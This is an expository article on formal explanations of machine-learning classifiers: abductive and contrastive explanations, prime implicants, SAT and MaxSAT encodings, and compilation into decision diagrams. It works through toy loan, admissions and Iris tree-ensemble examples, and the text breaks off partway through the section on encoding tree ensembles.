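# Formal abductive explanations of classifiers: prime implicants, compiled Boolean formulas and MaxSAT

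## What a formal explanation of a prediction is

A formal explanation of a prediction is a set of input features whose values provably force a machine-learning model to make that prediction. The best-known tools in explainable AI, the study of why trained models give the outputs they do, are LIME, Anchor and SHAP, which estimate which features mattered, mostly by sampling. Researchers in formal explanation instead translate the model into logic and analyze it with an automated reasoning program, so that the result covers every input the model could receive.

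Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, motivate the extra effort of formal explanation with a made-up example. Two friends, Clive and Bessie, apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank refuses Clive and gives as its reasons an age between 30 and 45 and an income between 50,000 and 70,000. It gives the same reasons for approving Bessie. These reasons therefore cannot explain why the bank refused Clive but approved Bessie.

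### Sufficient sets and abductive explanations

A classifier is a function, usually written κ (kappa), that takes the values of some features and returns one of several classes. Here it is always an already trained model, so it stays fixed during the explanation. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it may take, and the input space is the set of all combinations of those values. An instance is one such combination, v, together with the class κ(v) that the classifier gives it.

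Take a toy loan classifier with three yes-or-no features, writing 1 for yes. Feature x1 means that the applicant offers full collateral, x2 a steady income, x3 a clean repayment record. The classifier approves the loan exactly when this formula is true:

f = x1 or (x2 and x3)

The classifier refuses three of the eight possible applicants, written as 000, 001 and 010 with their feature values in order. The instance to explain is (1,1,1), an applicant who has all three attributes and gets the loan.

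A set X of features is a *sufficient set* for the instance v if the following holds:

for all x in the input space: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

When the features in X are fixed at their values in the instance, the class stays the same whatever values the other features take. Much of the literature calls such a set X a weak abductive explanation. With three features, there are only eight sets to check, and a set qualifies if no refused applicant matches the instance on the features in that set.

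| Features held at 1 | Refused applicants who still fit | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 000, 001, 010 | no |
| x1 | none | yes, minimal |
| x2 | 010 | no |
| x3 | 001 | no |
| x1, x2 | none | yes, but x2 can go |
| x1, x3 | none | yes, but x3 can go |
| x2, x3 | none | yes, minimal |
| x1, x2, x3 | none | yes, but not minimal |

An *abductive explanation*, or AXp, is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. The approved applicant has two, {x1} and {x2, x3}. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) notes that without this minimality requirement the definition would be trivial, since the set of all features is always sufficient. An AXp has no redundant features, but it need not be the shortest sufficient set. {x2, x3} is an AXp even though {x1} is shorter. Older papers use other names for AXps, and *On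 Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists two of them, "prime implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason".

A sufficient set stays sufficient when a feature is added, because any input that agrees with the instance on the larger set also agrees with it on the smaller one. Marques-Silva (2022) therefore shows in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that we can confirm a sufficient set of k features is minimal by removing each feature on its own. This takes k checks, instead of one for each of the 2ᵏ − 1 smaller subsets.

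The definition does not depend on how the classifier computes its function. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev apply it to a neural network with a single neuron, which adds two binary inputs, subtracts 0.5 and returns class 1 if the result is positive. For the input (1,0), the result is 0.5, so the network returns class 1. Changing the first feature to 0 gives −0.5 and changes the class, so the explanation must include that feature. Changing the second feature to 1 gives 1.5 and leaves the class the same, so the explanation can omit it.

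Formal explanations are useful even for decision trees, because the path from the root to a leaf is a correct rule for the class but can include superfluous tests. Marques-Silva gives an example from a small tree that an earlier project had trained on tic-tac-toe boards. For one board, the path tests five squares. Two of them are enough, because with an x in the bottom-right and top-right squares, all eight settings of the other three squares produce the same class.

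Features can also have more than two values. The same tutorial has a list of rules for recognising dolphins by gills, teeth, beak and a length of 3, 4 or 5, which gives 24 possible animals. The rules classify an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and length 5 as a dolphin, and the only abductive explanation is {gills, length}. Four of the 24 animals have no gills and length 5, and the rules classify all four as dolphins. The same would be true with length 3, but the explanation can't be widened to "any length except 4" because the definition fixes each feature in it to its exact value.

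### What could change the prediction

A refused applicant may care less about what forced the refusal than about what would have to be different. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, gave that second question a formal counterpart. A *contrastive explanation*, or CXp, is a minimal set Y of features for which this holds:

there is an x in the input space such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

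This formula has "there is" where the earlier one had "for all", so one altered input is enough. That input may differ from the instance only in the features in Y.

For the approved applicant, the contrastive explanations are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, which can be read from the table. If only x3 is fixed, x1 and x2 can change to give 001, which is rejected. If only x2 is fixed, x1 and x3 can change to give 010, which is also rejected. Varying x1 alone cannot change the prediction, because income and record together still secure approval. Varying x2 and x3 cannot change it either, because the collateral is enough. In general, varying a set of features can change the prediction exactly when the remaining features, held fixed, are not sufficient for it. Every abductive explanation therefore shares at least one feature with every contrastive one, and algorithms can use this relation to compute either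 kind from the other.

A contrastive explanation identifies which features have to change but not what values they should take, so it is not full advice to an applicant. This is one way it can differ from a counterfactual explanation, though some papers use the two terms interchangeably. It also doesn't specify which other class results. According to psychological work on explanation, people ask why one thing happened instead of a particular other thing, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev concede that their definition is looser than that. Replacing "κ(x) ≠ κ(v)" with "κ(x) = d", where d is the particular class of interest, easily fixes this.

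### The same case as clauses

Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible inputs, so checking a table row by row becomes impossible after a few dozen features. Logic makes it possible to avoid listing every row, but explaining how requires some terminology.

A *literal* is a true-or-false variable or its negation, such as x1 or "not x1". A *clause* is an "or" of literals. For example, (not x2 or not x3) is true unless x2 and x3 are both true. A formula in *conjunctive normal form*, or CNF, is an "and" of clauses, so an assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies the formula only if it satisfies every clause. The satisfiability problem, SAT, is to decide whether such an assignment exists, and a *SAT solver* is a program that finds one or proves that none exists. SAT is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula. Even so, Marques-Silva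 reports that modern solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses.

A set X is sufficient exactly when it has no counterexample, meaning an input that agrees with the instance on X but gets a different class. A solver searches for a single assignment, so it can test this claim about all inputs by looking for a counterexample. X is sufficient if the solver proves that none exists, and not sufficient if it finds one. This single query is the *sufficiency test* (many papers call it an entailment check).

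For the toy classifier, "the loan is refused" is the negation of x1 or (x2 and x3), which comes to two clauses:

(not x1) and (not x2 or not x3)

The three assignments that satisfy both clauses are the three refused applicants. The instance (1,1,1) adds three clauses of one literal each, (x1), (x2) and (x3), which fix the features at their values. The five clauses cannot all be true together, because the classifier approves (1,1,1).

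The first two clauses are *hard*, meaning every solution must satisfy them, because they require the prediction to change. The other three are *soft*, meaning any of them can be dropped, and dropping (x1) lets x1 vary. The soft clause (x1) contradicts the hard clause (not x1), and the soft clauses (x2) and (x3) together contradict the hard clause (not x2 or not x3). A set of clauses that cannot all be satisfied together is an *unsatisfiable core*. Because the hard clauses are always present, a core is usually described by its soft clauses only. The soft clauses (x1) and (x2) also form a core, but it is not minimal, since (x1) is enough without (x2). Cores correspond to sufficient sets, and the minimal cores, {x1} and {x2, x3}, are the abductive explanations.

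The same clauses also give the contrastive explanations, which are the minimal sets of soft clauses whose removal makes the rest satisfiable. For example, if (x1) and (x2) are removed, the assignment 001 satisfies all the remaining clauses. Each soft clause may also carry a weight, the penalty for violating it. *MaxSAT* is the problem of satisfying all the hard clauses while maximizing the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses. With weight 1 on each feature, the highest achievable total here is 1, because the applicants 001 and 010 each satisfy one soft clause and violate two.

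Marques-Silva's tutorial works through a version of this case in which the two kinds of explanation are swapped. The hard clauses are (not x1 or not x2) and (not x1 or not x3). The minimal cores are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, and the minimal removals are {x1} and {x2, x3}.

A real model needs more variables than its features supply. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, gives the general recipe for models with yes-or-no features and two classes:

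- A CNF formula T encodes the model, with auxiliary variables for intermediate results and one variable for the class.
- For each feature, a switch hᵢ is true exactly when xᵢ has the value vᵢ that it has in the instance.
- A further variable o is true exactly when the class is the original one.

The hard clauses are those in T, those that define the switches and o, and the clause (not o). The soft clauses are the switches h₁, h₂ and so on. In the toy case every feature has the value 1, so each switch is equivalent to its feature and the feature can replace it.

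### One instance, every input

Explanations of single predictions are often called "local", which for sampling methods usually means that the explanation aims to be valid for inputs near the instance. An abductive explanation holds for every input that shares the feature values it names, however far that input is from the instance. The set {x1} came from the applicant (1,1,1), but its rule, that collateral secures approval, holds for all four applicants with collateral, including (1,0,0), who shares nothing else with the first. Marques-Silva's 2026 overview calls such explanations "localized", meaning that they are computed for a particular instance but hold everywhere.

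The available rules depend on the instance. Applicant (1,0,0) has only the explanation {x1}, because this applicant has neither a steady income nor a clean record. The refused applicant (0,0,1) has the single explanation {x1, x2}, because lacking both collateral and a steady income is enough for refusal, even with a clean record.

This is also why what happened to Bessie and Clive cannot happen with abductive explanations. If the same feature values were sufficient for her approval and for his refusal, the classifier would have to assign both classes to any applicant with those values, but a function returns only one output for each input.

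The guarantee concerns only the classifier. If the bank's model is unfair or bad at predicting defaults, an abductive explanation still correctly describes what that model does. The definition also treats every combination of values as possible, a limitation that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list among the open challenges of the field. Suppose nobody could have a clean repayment record without a steady income. Then x3 alone would be sufficient for every applicant who could exist, but the definition would still require {x2, x3} because it also covers the impossible applicant 001.

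The word "abductive" comes from the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who used "abduction" for reasoning from an observation back to a hypothesis that would explain it. In logic, an abduction problem has a background theory, a set of possible hypotheses and a manifestation to explain. A solution is a subset of the hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the manifestation. Here the encoded model is the theory, the feature values are the hypotheses and the prediction is the manifestation. The consistency condition always holds, because the instance makes all the hypotheses true at once. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) sets out this correspondence, and Marques-Silva repeats the argument in reply to a recent paper that had doubted it. The formal match is exact, but the ordinary sense of "abduction"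 fits less well. A doctor who reasons from symptoms to a disease guesses at something unobserved, whereas every feature value of the instance is already known and the only question is which of them suffice for the prediction.

### Where the idea came from, and two ways to compute it

The oldest concept behind these explanations is the *prime implicant*, a conjunction of literals that makes a Boolean function true but no longer does so if any literal is removed. The toy function f has two, "x1" and "x2 and x3", and these are the abductive explanations of (1,1,1). More generally, for a classifier with yes-or-no features, the abductive explanations of an instance are the prime implicants of the function "the class is c" that agree with the instance. In 1952, W. V. Quine used prime implicants in a method for simplifying Boolean formulas.

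A second precursor is Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, which starts from a device whose behaviour contradicts the assumption that all its components work. A conflict is a minimal set of components that cannot all be working, and a diagnosis is a minimal set whose failure would remove the contradiction. Marques-Silva translates this theory to classifiers by treating each feature as a component, taking "working" to mean that the feature keeps its value, and adding the false observation that the class is something other than c. The conflicts are then the abductive explanations and the diagnoses are the contrastive ones. He admits that the translation can look somewhat artificial, but the relation between the two kinds of explanation rests on Reiter's theorem about conflicts and diagnoses.

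Two teams then independently brought these ideas to machine learning. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, mid-2018) defined prime implicant explanations for classifiers that compare a computed probability with a threshold. In one example, a classifier decides university admissions from work experience, first-time application, entrance exam and grades. A student who is positive on all four is admitted, and the decision has three explanations: experience and grades; experience, first application and exam; or first application, exam and grades. A student with experience and a first application but a failed exam and poor grades is rejected, and the failed exam and poor grades together are the whole explanation.

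One approach is to compile the classifier once into a decision diagram, a graph that branches on one feature at a time from the top until it reaches a yes or a no. The diagram gives the same decision as the original classifier on every input, and its form means that many questions, including the search for prime implicants, take little computation to answer. Building the diagram can take much more, because in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the number of features.

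*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018), a preprint that appeared at AAAI in early 2019, took the other approach and introduced the abductive framing. The method leaves the model's structure mostly unchanged, writes it as constraints, and calls a solver for every sufficiency test. It works for any model that can be written as constraints a solver can handle. The experiments used neural networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

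Both papers explain the classification of one Republican member of the US Congress from 16 recorded votes. Shih and colleagues found 30 explanations for a Bayesian classifier's decision, the shortest nine votes long. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and got explanations of three to five votes, which they called impressive and tentatively attributed to neural networks generalising better. These figures reflect differences between the models and hardly any between the two methods. The networks and the Bayesian classifier are different functions, and both methods would give the same set of explanations for the same function because their definitions of an explanation are equivalent.

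The routes differ in when most of the computation happens. Compilation does it up front, and each further question then takes little work, which suits a small model with thousands of decisions to explain. The solver route builds no diagram, but every test is a new search that could in principle take exponential time, and a single explanation may need as many tests as there are features. Marques-Silva, a founder of the solver route, writes that compiling complex models "raises very significant scalability challenges".

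## Compiling a classifier into a decision diagram

An *ordered binary decision diagram*, or OBDD, is a decision diagram in which all paths test the features in the same order, although a path may skip some. Each internal node tests one feature and has one outgoing edge for the value 0 and one for the value 1. With the order x1, x2, x3, the toy loan classifier, x1 or (x2 and x3), needs three internal nodes:

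| Node | If the feature is 0 | If the feature is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | go to x2 | approve |
| x2 | refuse | go to x3 |
| x3 | refuse | approve |

A full decision tree over three features has seven internal nodes. It shrinks to three when we merge nodes from which all further decisions are identical and delete any node whose two edges lead to the same place. For a given feature order, each function has exactly one fully reduced diagram.

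We can test whether a set X of features is sufficient for the approved applicant (1,1,1) by deleting the 0-edge of every node that tests a feature in X, then looking for a path from the top to a refusal. With X = {x1}, the only edge left at the top leads straight to approval, so {x1} is sufficient. With X = {x2}, the path x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0 still reaches a refusal, which gives the counterexample 010. The search follows each edge at most once, so the test takes time linear in the size of the diagram. The test is correct because no path tests the same feature twice. In an arbitrary flowchart, a path could require x1 to be 0 at one node and 1 at another, which no applicant could satisfy.

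### From a probability threshold to a diagram

A naive Bayes classifier starts from a prior probability for the class and updates it for each feature, on the assumption that the features are independent within each class. It then compares the final probability with a threshold to output yes or no. A decision diagram can represent the resulting function exactly.

Shih and colleagues build the diagram with a simplified version of an algorithm that Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche published in 2003. The algorithm branches on one feature at a time. Fixing the values of some features leaves another naive Bayes classifier over the remaining features, with an adjusted prior. The algorithm merges two branches if their classifiers make the same decisions, even when their probabilities differ.

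Their university admissions classifier shows how many nodes this saves. The diagram tests the features in the order experience, first application, exam, grades, with a threshold of 0.5 on the probability of admission. For four of the eight combinations of the first three features, the decision depends on the grades. In all four, the probability is between 0.61 and 0.99 with good grades and between 0.006 and 0.26 with poor ones, so they can share one node that tests the grades. The finished diagram has six internal nodes, compared with 15 in the full tree.

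For n features with at most b values each, the number of nodes grows at most in proportion to b^(n/2). The diagram is widest in the middle. Few combinations of values lead to nodes near the top. Near the bottom, few features remain and the leftover classifiers differ only in their priors, so few can behave differently. For latent-tree classifiers, which are Bayesian networks with hidden variables between the class and the features, Shih and colleagues proved a weaker bound of b^(3n/4).

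Both bounds are exponential, and a much better one is unlikely, because compiling even a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard. The proof uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes the weight of one feature, and the classifier answers yes when the features set to 1 outweigh those set to 0. A tie counts as a no, so exactly half of all inputs get a yes if no equal split exists, and fewer than half do if one exists. Counting the yes inputs takes linear time on an OBDD, so a polynomial-time compiler would also solve the splitting problem in polynomial time.

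### Listing the explanations

To get explanations from the finished diagram, Shih and colleagues adapt a recursive procedure for prime implicants that Olivier Coudert and Jean Christophe Madre published in 1993. Let x be the feature at the top of the diagram, and let f₀ and f₁ be the functions that remain when x is 0 and when x is 1. The prime implicants of the whole function are then:

- the prime implicants of "f₀ and f₁", which do not mention x;
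- "x is 0" combined with each prime implicant of f₀ that is not already in the list;
- "x is 1" combined with each prime implicant of f₁ that is not already in the list.

In the toy diagram, f₀ is "x2 and x3" and f₁ is always true. Their conjunction is "x2 and x3", which is the first prime implicant. The function f₀ alone yields the same term, so the procedure discards the duplicate. Because f₁ is always true, it yields "x1" alone, which is the second prime implicant. These two prime implicants are the explanations for the applicant (1,1,1).

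The output is itself a diagram, with three edges per node for "0", "1" and "not mentioned". A function can have a huge number of prime implicants of which only a few agree with a particular instance, so Shih and colleagues also wrote a version that skips every branch the instance contradicts. They ran both on four compiled classifiers and averaged over 50 instances:

| Dataset | Features | All prime implicants: time, diagram size | One instance only: time, diagram size |
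|---|---|---|---|
| votes | 16 | 0.04 s, 2,144 | 0.02 s, 139 |
| spect | 22 | 0.06 s, 3,130 | 0.02 s, 437 |
| msnbc | 16 | 0.07 s, 5,086 | 0.02 s, 446 |
| nltcs | 15 | 0.03 s, 432 | 0.02 s, 111 |

The "votes" row is for the Bayesian classifier of members of Congress described earlier. It is 91% accurate, and its diagram has 630 nodes, although 65,536 voting records are possible. Across all of those records, its predictions have only 506 different explanations, each 9 to 13 votes long. Explaining a sample of members one by one could not establish that every possible explanation contains at least nine votes.

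For each of the 32,256 records classified as Republican, the same diagram also gave the smallest set of yes votes that would keep the classification if the member's other yes votes became no votes. The most common set was the yes votes on a freeze of physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador, and crime. These were the three issues on which the fewest Republicans in the data had voted no.

### More compact circuits

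Decision diagrams are one of several ways to represent a function that researchers in *knowledge compilation* study. They look for representations that let them answer chosen questions about the function quickly, and ask how much larger the representation becomes as a result. They usually start with a circuit of and-gates and or-gates with negation only at the inputs.

A circuit is *decomposable* if the parts that feed an and-gate never share a feature. Each part can then be satisfied separately, so checking whether any input gets a yes takes linear time. Such a circuit is a DNNF (decomposable negation normal form). If, in addition, no two parts that feed an or-gate can be true together, the circuit is *deterministic* and is called a d-DNNF. Counting the inputs that get a yes is then fast, because the counts for the parts of an or-gate add up. The toy function is not deterministic when written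 as "x1 or (x2 and x3)", since both parts are true for (1,1,1). Rewriting it as "x1 or (not x1 and x2 and x3)" makes it deterministic. The first part covers four applicants and the second covers one, which gives the five approvals out of eight.

*Sentential decision diagrams*, or SDDs, satisfy stricter versions of both conditions. This lets a program join two SDDs with "and" or "or" in polynomial time and negate one in linear time, so it can build an SDD for a large circuit gate by gate. Every OBDD is an SDD, but *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) reports that an SDD can be exponentially smaller than an equivalent OBDD.

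Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021) showed in *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* that three fast operations are enough to compute an explanation: fixing some features at given values, checking whether any input still gets a yes, and checking whether every input does. With these, an algorithm can start from the full set of features and try to drop each one in turn, using one fast test per feature. OBDDs, SDDs and d-DNNFs all support these operations. A plain DNNF has no fast check that every input gets a yes, but it still works if each class has its own circuit and, for every input, exactly one circuit is true. The algorithm then tests whether the circuit of any other class can still be satisfied.

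Huang and colleagues trained decision trees on 11 datasets and compiled them into d-DNNFs of 14 to 484 nodes and SDDs of 12 to 96 nodes. Listing every abductive and contrastive explanation of an instance always took less than 0.2 seconds. For the largest model, the slowest instance took 0.193 seconds with the d-DNNF and 0.009 seconds with the SDD. One dataset had 4,702 features, but its d-DNNF had only 22 nodes, so the model can have used very few of them. The timings are good evidence that listing explanations is fast for small models, but they are little evidence of how long it would take for large ones.

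### Neural networks and random forests

A neuron is a Boolean function if its inputs are 0 or 1 and it outputs 1 exactly when their weighted sum reaches a threshold. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. When C is 0, at least one of A and B must be 1 to reach the threshold, and when C is 1, both must be. Shi, Shih and colleagues compile each neuron separately, connect the results as the neurons are connected in the network, and turn the combined circuit into an SDD from the inputs upward.

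Their main test was a small convolutional network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. The network was 98.74% accurate. Its SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges, for a function with 2^256 possible inputs. For one image of a zero, the shortest explanation was three white pixels. If those three stay white, the network outputs "zero" whatever the other 253 pixels are. Shi and colleagues then filled in the other pixels so that the picture looked like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero. The explanation was correct, and it showed how little the network relied on the digit's shape.

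They also compared two networks trained to separate ones from twos, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. Over all possible images, it took an average of 11.77 pixel flips to change the first network's answer and 3.62 to change the second's. A SAT solver can find the number of flips for one image, but an average over 2^256 images requires counting, which the SDD makes feasible. Almost all of those images are noise, however. The gap was much smaller over the test images, where the averages were 4.47 and 2.61.

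The precision of the weights limits this method. If the weights are whole numbers, a neuron with n inputs has an OBDD with on the order of n × W nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. This is because after any number of inputs only the running total matters, and it can take a limited number of values. Decimal weights become whole numbers after multiplication by a power of ten, so each extra digit of precision makes W about ten times larger. For a single neuron with 256 inputs, Shi and colleagues got about 97.8% accuracy with one digit and 98.6% with two. With five digits, all ten compilations ran out of memory. Rounding the weights loses little accuracy here, but the explanations are then exact only for the rounded neuron.

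A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote on the class. *Large Random Forests* (2019) describes how to merge the trees one at a time into a single decision diagram that gives the same class as the forest for every input. Trees usually compare numeric features with thresholds, so the values of those features must first be divided into intervals. Choi, Shih and colleagues (2020) found in *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* that an encoding suited to satisfiability questions may not be suited to computing prime implicants, and they proposed one that is.

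Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, handle the voting with a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that each put two values in order. For truth values, the larger of a and b is "a or b" and the smaller is "a and b". After the network sorts the trees' votes from true to false, output k is true exactly when at least k trees voted yes. Replacing each vote with its tree's formula gives a formula for the whole forest that contains only the original features. The clause encodings that solvers use, by contrast, need auxiliary variables to express a majority.

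Keeping to the original features matters because Ji and Darwiche then convert the circuits into decision graphs, from which they can compute the *complete reason* for a decision in linear time. The complete reason is a single condition on the instance from which all the decision's explanations follow. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) illustrates it with a patient, Susan, whom a classifier judges susceptible to a disease. The complete reason is that she is at least 55 and either has blood type A or is overweight. Its prime implicants are the two abductive explanations, age with blood type and age with weight. The condition is also an "and" of two clauses, which give the contrastive explanations, age alone and blood type together with weight.

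In their experiments, Ji and Darwiche compiled forests much more efficiently than earlier compilers had. They concede that solver-based methods can still handle forests with more trees and that compilation requires more computation. But compilation produces the full set of explanations for a decision, whereas solver-based methods are usually meant to find one.

### Models that need no compilation

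For some models, a program can test sufficiency quickly without compilation. In a decision tree, a set of features is sufficient if every path to a different class includes a test on one of those features that the instance fails. A program can check each path in turn, so it can find one explanation in polynomial time.

As with the tic-tac-toe board, the explanation is often shorter than the path. The toy diagram, read as a tree, has four paths, and two of them contain a redundant condition. Applicant (0,1,1) follows x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 1 to approval, but x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 are enough. Applicant (0,1,0) follows x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0 to refusal, but x1 = 0 and x3 = 0 are enough. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports the same redundancy in one of three paths of a tree from a machine-learning textbook by Z.-H. Zhou. That tree tests whether y exceeds 0.73 and, if it does not, whether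 x exceeds 0.64. Any point with x above 0.64 gets the same class whatever y is, so the condition on y is redundant on that path.

Izza and Ignatiev (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found redundant conditions throughout trees from different learning algorithms and in many published ones. Better learning algorithms would not solve this, because they proved that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without redundancy. For some functions, the superfluous part of a path can be arbitrarily larger than the explanation. They conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees should not count as interpretable. That seems too strong, since their algorithms remove the redundancy in negligible time, but the redundancy is a good reason not to present a raw path as the explanation.

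Linear classifiers and naive Bayes are even easier to explain. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, showed that sorting the features is enough to find a smallest explanation. Both kinds of model add up one score per feature and answer yes if the total is positive. The method computes how far the total would fall if each feature alone took its worst possible value. It then fixes features in order, largest fall first, until the combined falls of the remaining features are smaller than the current total. Those features can vary freely without changing the answer, and this order leaves as many of them free as possible.

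The paper's example classifier predicts whether a radio listener is young from which of four stations the listener likes. For one listener, the total is 2.56, and changing the answers about the four stations could lower it by at most 6.43, 5.90, 0.00 and 2.49 respectively. The third value is zero because the listener's answer about that station already counts as much as it can against being young. If the third and fourth answers vary, the total falls by at most 2.49 and stays positive, so the smallest explanation consists of the first two answers. The paper also gives an algorithm for listing further explanations with only a short computation between them.

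This result weakens the case for using the 2018 method on naive Bayes classifiers, its original application. Compiling such a classifier is NP-hard, but explaining one of its decisions takes little more than a sort. Compilation is still useful for questions about the whole model, as with the 506 explanations of the voting classifier.

A *monotonic* classifier never moves to a lower class when a feature's value increases. A model that computes a student's grade from several marks, for example, should be monotonic. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) presents an algorithm that explains such a model by running it, without inspecting its internals. As Marques-Silva describes it, the algorithm keeps two copies of the instance and frees one feature at a time, setting it to its lowest value in one copy and its highest in the other. If both copies keep the original class, every instance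 between them also has that class, so the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm restores the feature's original value in both copies.

The toy classifier is monotonic. For (1,1,1), freeing x1 gives the copies (0,1,1) and (1,1,1), which are both approved. Freeing x2 as well lowers the first copy to (0,0,1), which is refused, so x2 is fixed at 1 again. Freeing x3 instead lowers it to (0,1,0), which is also refused, so x3 stays fixed too. The explanation is therefore {x2, x3}. For other families of classifiers, such as random forests, finding even one explanation is computationally hard.

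### When compilation pays off, and how it fails

Compilation is useful for explaining many decisions of one small model and for answering questions about counts, averages or complete lists. It is wasted effort for a single explanation of a decision tree or a linear model. The diagram of a larger model may not fit in memory.

The order of the features can determine whether the diagram fits in memory. The toy classifier needs four nodes instead of three if the order is x2, x1, x3. The effect is far larger for a function that is true when at least one of 20 pairs of features has both members true. Its diagram has 40 internal nodes if the members of each pair are next to each other in the order, but more than two million if all the first members come before all the second members. The second order requires a separate node for every combination of first members, because each combination leaves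 a different condition on the second members. For some functions, no order gives a small diagram.

A small diagram doesn't guarantee a short list of explanations. In *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, de Colnet and Marquis (2023) recall that some functions of n variables have on the order of 3ⁿ/n prime implicants, more than the 2ⁿ possible inputs once n is large enough. Such a list is too long to read, so the wait for each new explanation matters in practice. For decision-DNNFs, a form that includes OBDDs and decision trees, de Colnet and Marquis gave an algorithm that produces k prime implicants in time polynomial in k and the size of the circuit.

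Restricting the list to the explanations of one instance seems to make the problem harder. De Colnet and Marquis proved that an efficient algorithm for this, even one that worked only for decision trees, would also efficiently list all minimal hitting sets of any collection of sets. A hitting set shares at least one element with every set in the collection, and whether the minimal ones can be listed efficiently is a long-standing open question. The algorithm of Huang and colleagues does list the explanations of one instance, but only by calling a SAT solver once for each explanation.

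In *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants*, Liem and Dubslaff (2026) try to avoid listing every prime implicant. They start from Coudert and Madre's procedure, which stores the whole set as a decision diagram. For each feature, one extra variable records whether a prime implicant mentions the feature, and another records the required value. Earlier tools listed all the prime implicants and then discarded the unwanted ones, which worked only for small cases. Liem and Dubslaff filter the diagram directly. They can keep the prime implicants that match at least one input from a chosen set, those that match every input in the set, or those that match nothing outside it.

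Their example is a configurable email program with eight valid configurations, and they ask what makes deciphering slow. Encryption requires exactly one of three methods, Caesar, AES or RSA, and the last two are slow. Without a filter there are five prime implicants. Two describe impossible programs, one without the basic email function and one with the Caesar method but no encryption. The filter leaves three causes: AES, RSA, and encryption without Caesar. A further step keeps only encryption without Caesar, because it covers every slow configuration. Liem and Dubslaff have released the software but leave measuring its speed to future work, so it isn't yet known how much larger a problem the filtered diagrams can handle.

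## Encoding tree ensembles and neural networks as clauses

The solver-based approach needs clauses that reproduce the trained model exactly, so the main task is to replace measurements and arithmetic with true-or-false variables. This works especially well for *tree ensembles*, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, as random forests and boosted trees do. In a boosted-tree model, each tree adds a positive or negative score to one class's total, and the model predicts the class with the highest total.

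*Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) works through a small boosted-tree model of the Iris data, which contain sepal and petal measurements of flowers from three species. The model has six trees, two for each species. T1 and T4 score setosa, T2 and T5 score versicolor, and T3 and T6 score virginica. The table lists every path through these trees and the score at its end.

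| Species | Conditions on the path | T1, T2 or T3 | T4, T5 or T6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| setosa | petal length < 2.45 | 0.42762 | 0.29522 |
| setosa | petal length ≥ 2.45 | −0.21853 | −0.19674 |
| versicolor | sepal width < 2.95, petal width < 1.7 | 0.36131 | no such path |
| versicolor | sepal width < 2.95, petal width ≥ 1.7 | −0.18947 | no such path |
| versicolor | sepal width < 2.95, petal length < 4.85 | no such path | 0.27994 |
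| versicolor | sepal width < 2.95, petal length ≥ 4.85 | no such path | −0.11330 |
| versicolor | sepal width ≥ 2.95, petal length < 3 | −0.21356 | −0.18999 |
| versicolor | sepal width ≥ 2.95, petal length ≥ 3 | −0.03830 | −0.02829 |
| virginica | petal length < 4.75 | −0.21869 | −0.19776 |
| virginica | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width < 1.7 | 0.08182 | 0.08067 |
| virginica | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width ≥ 1.7 | 0.42282 | 0.30170 |

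The instance to explain is a flower with sepal length 5.1, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2. Its totals are 0.72284 for setosa, −0.40355 for versicolor and −0.41645 for virginica, so the model predicts setosa.

### From measurements to intervals

Petal length can take infinitely many values, but the model compares it with only four thresholds, 2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85, which divide its range into five intervals. Sepal width and petal width have one threshold each, so each has two intervals. No tree tests sepal length, so it has a single interval. Together, these intervals divide the input space into 5 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 20 boxes.

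The model gives the same class everywhere inside a box. Two flowers in the same box pass or fail every test together, because each test compares a feature with one of the listed thresholds and no threshold lies between the two flowers' values. They therefore follow the same path in every tree and get the same scores and the same class. This means the encoding can replace each measurement with the interval that contains it without changing the predicted class. An explanation that fixes petal length at 1.4 also holds for every other petal length below 2.45.

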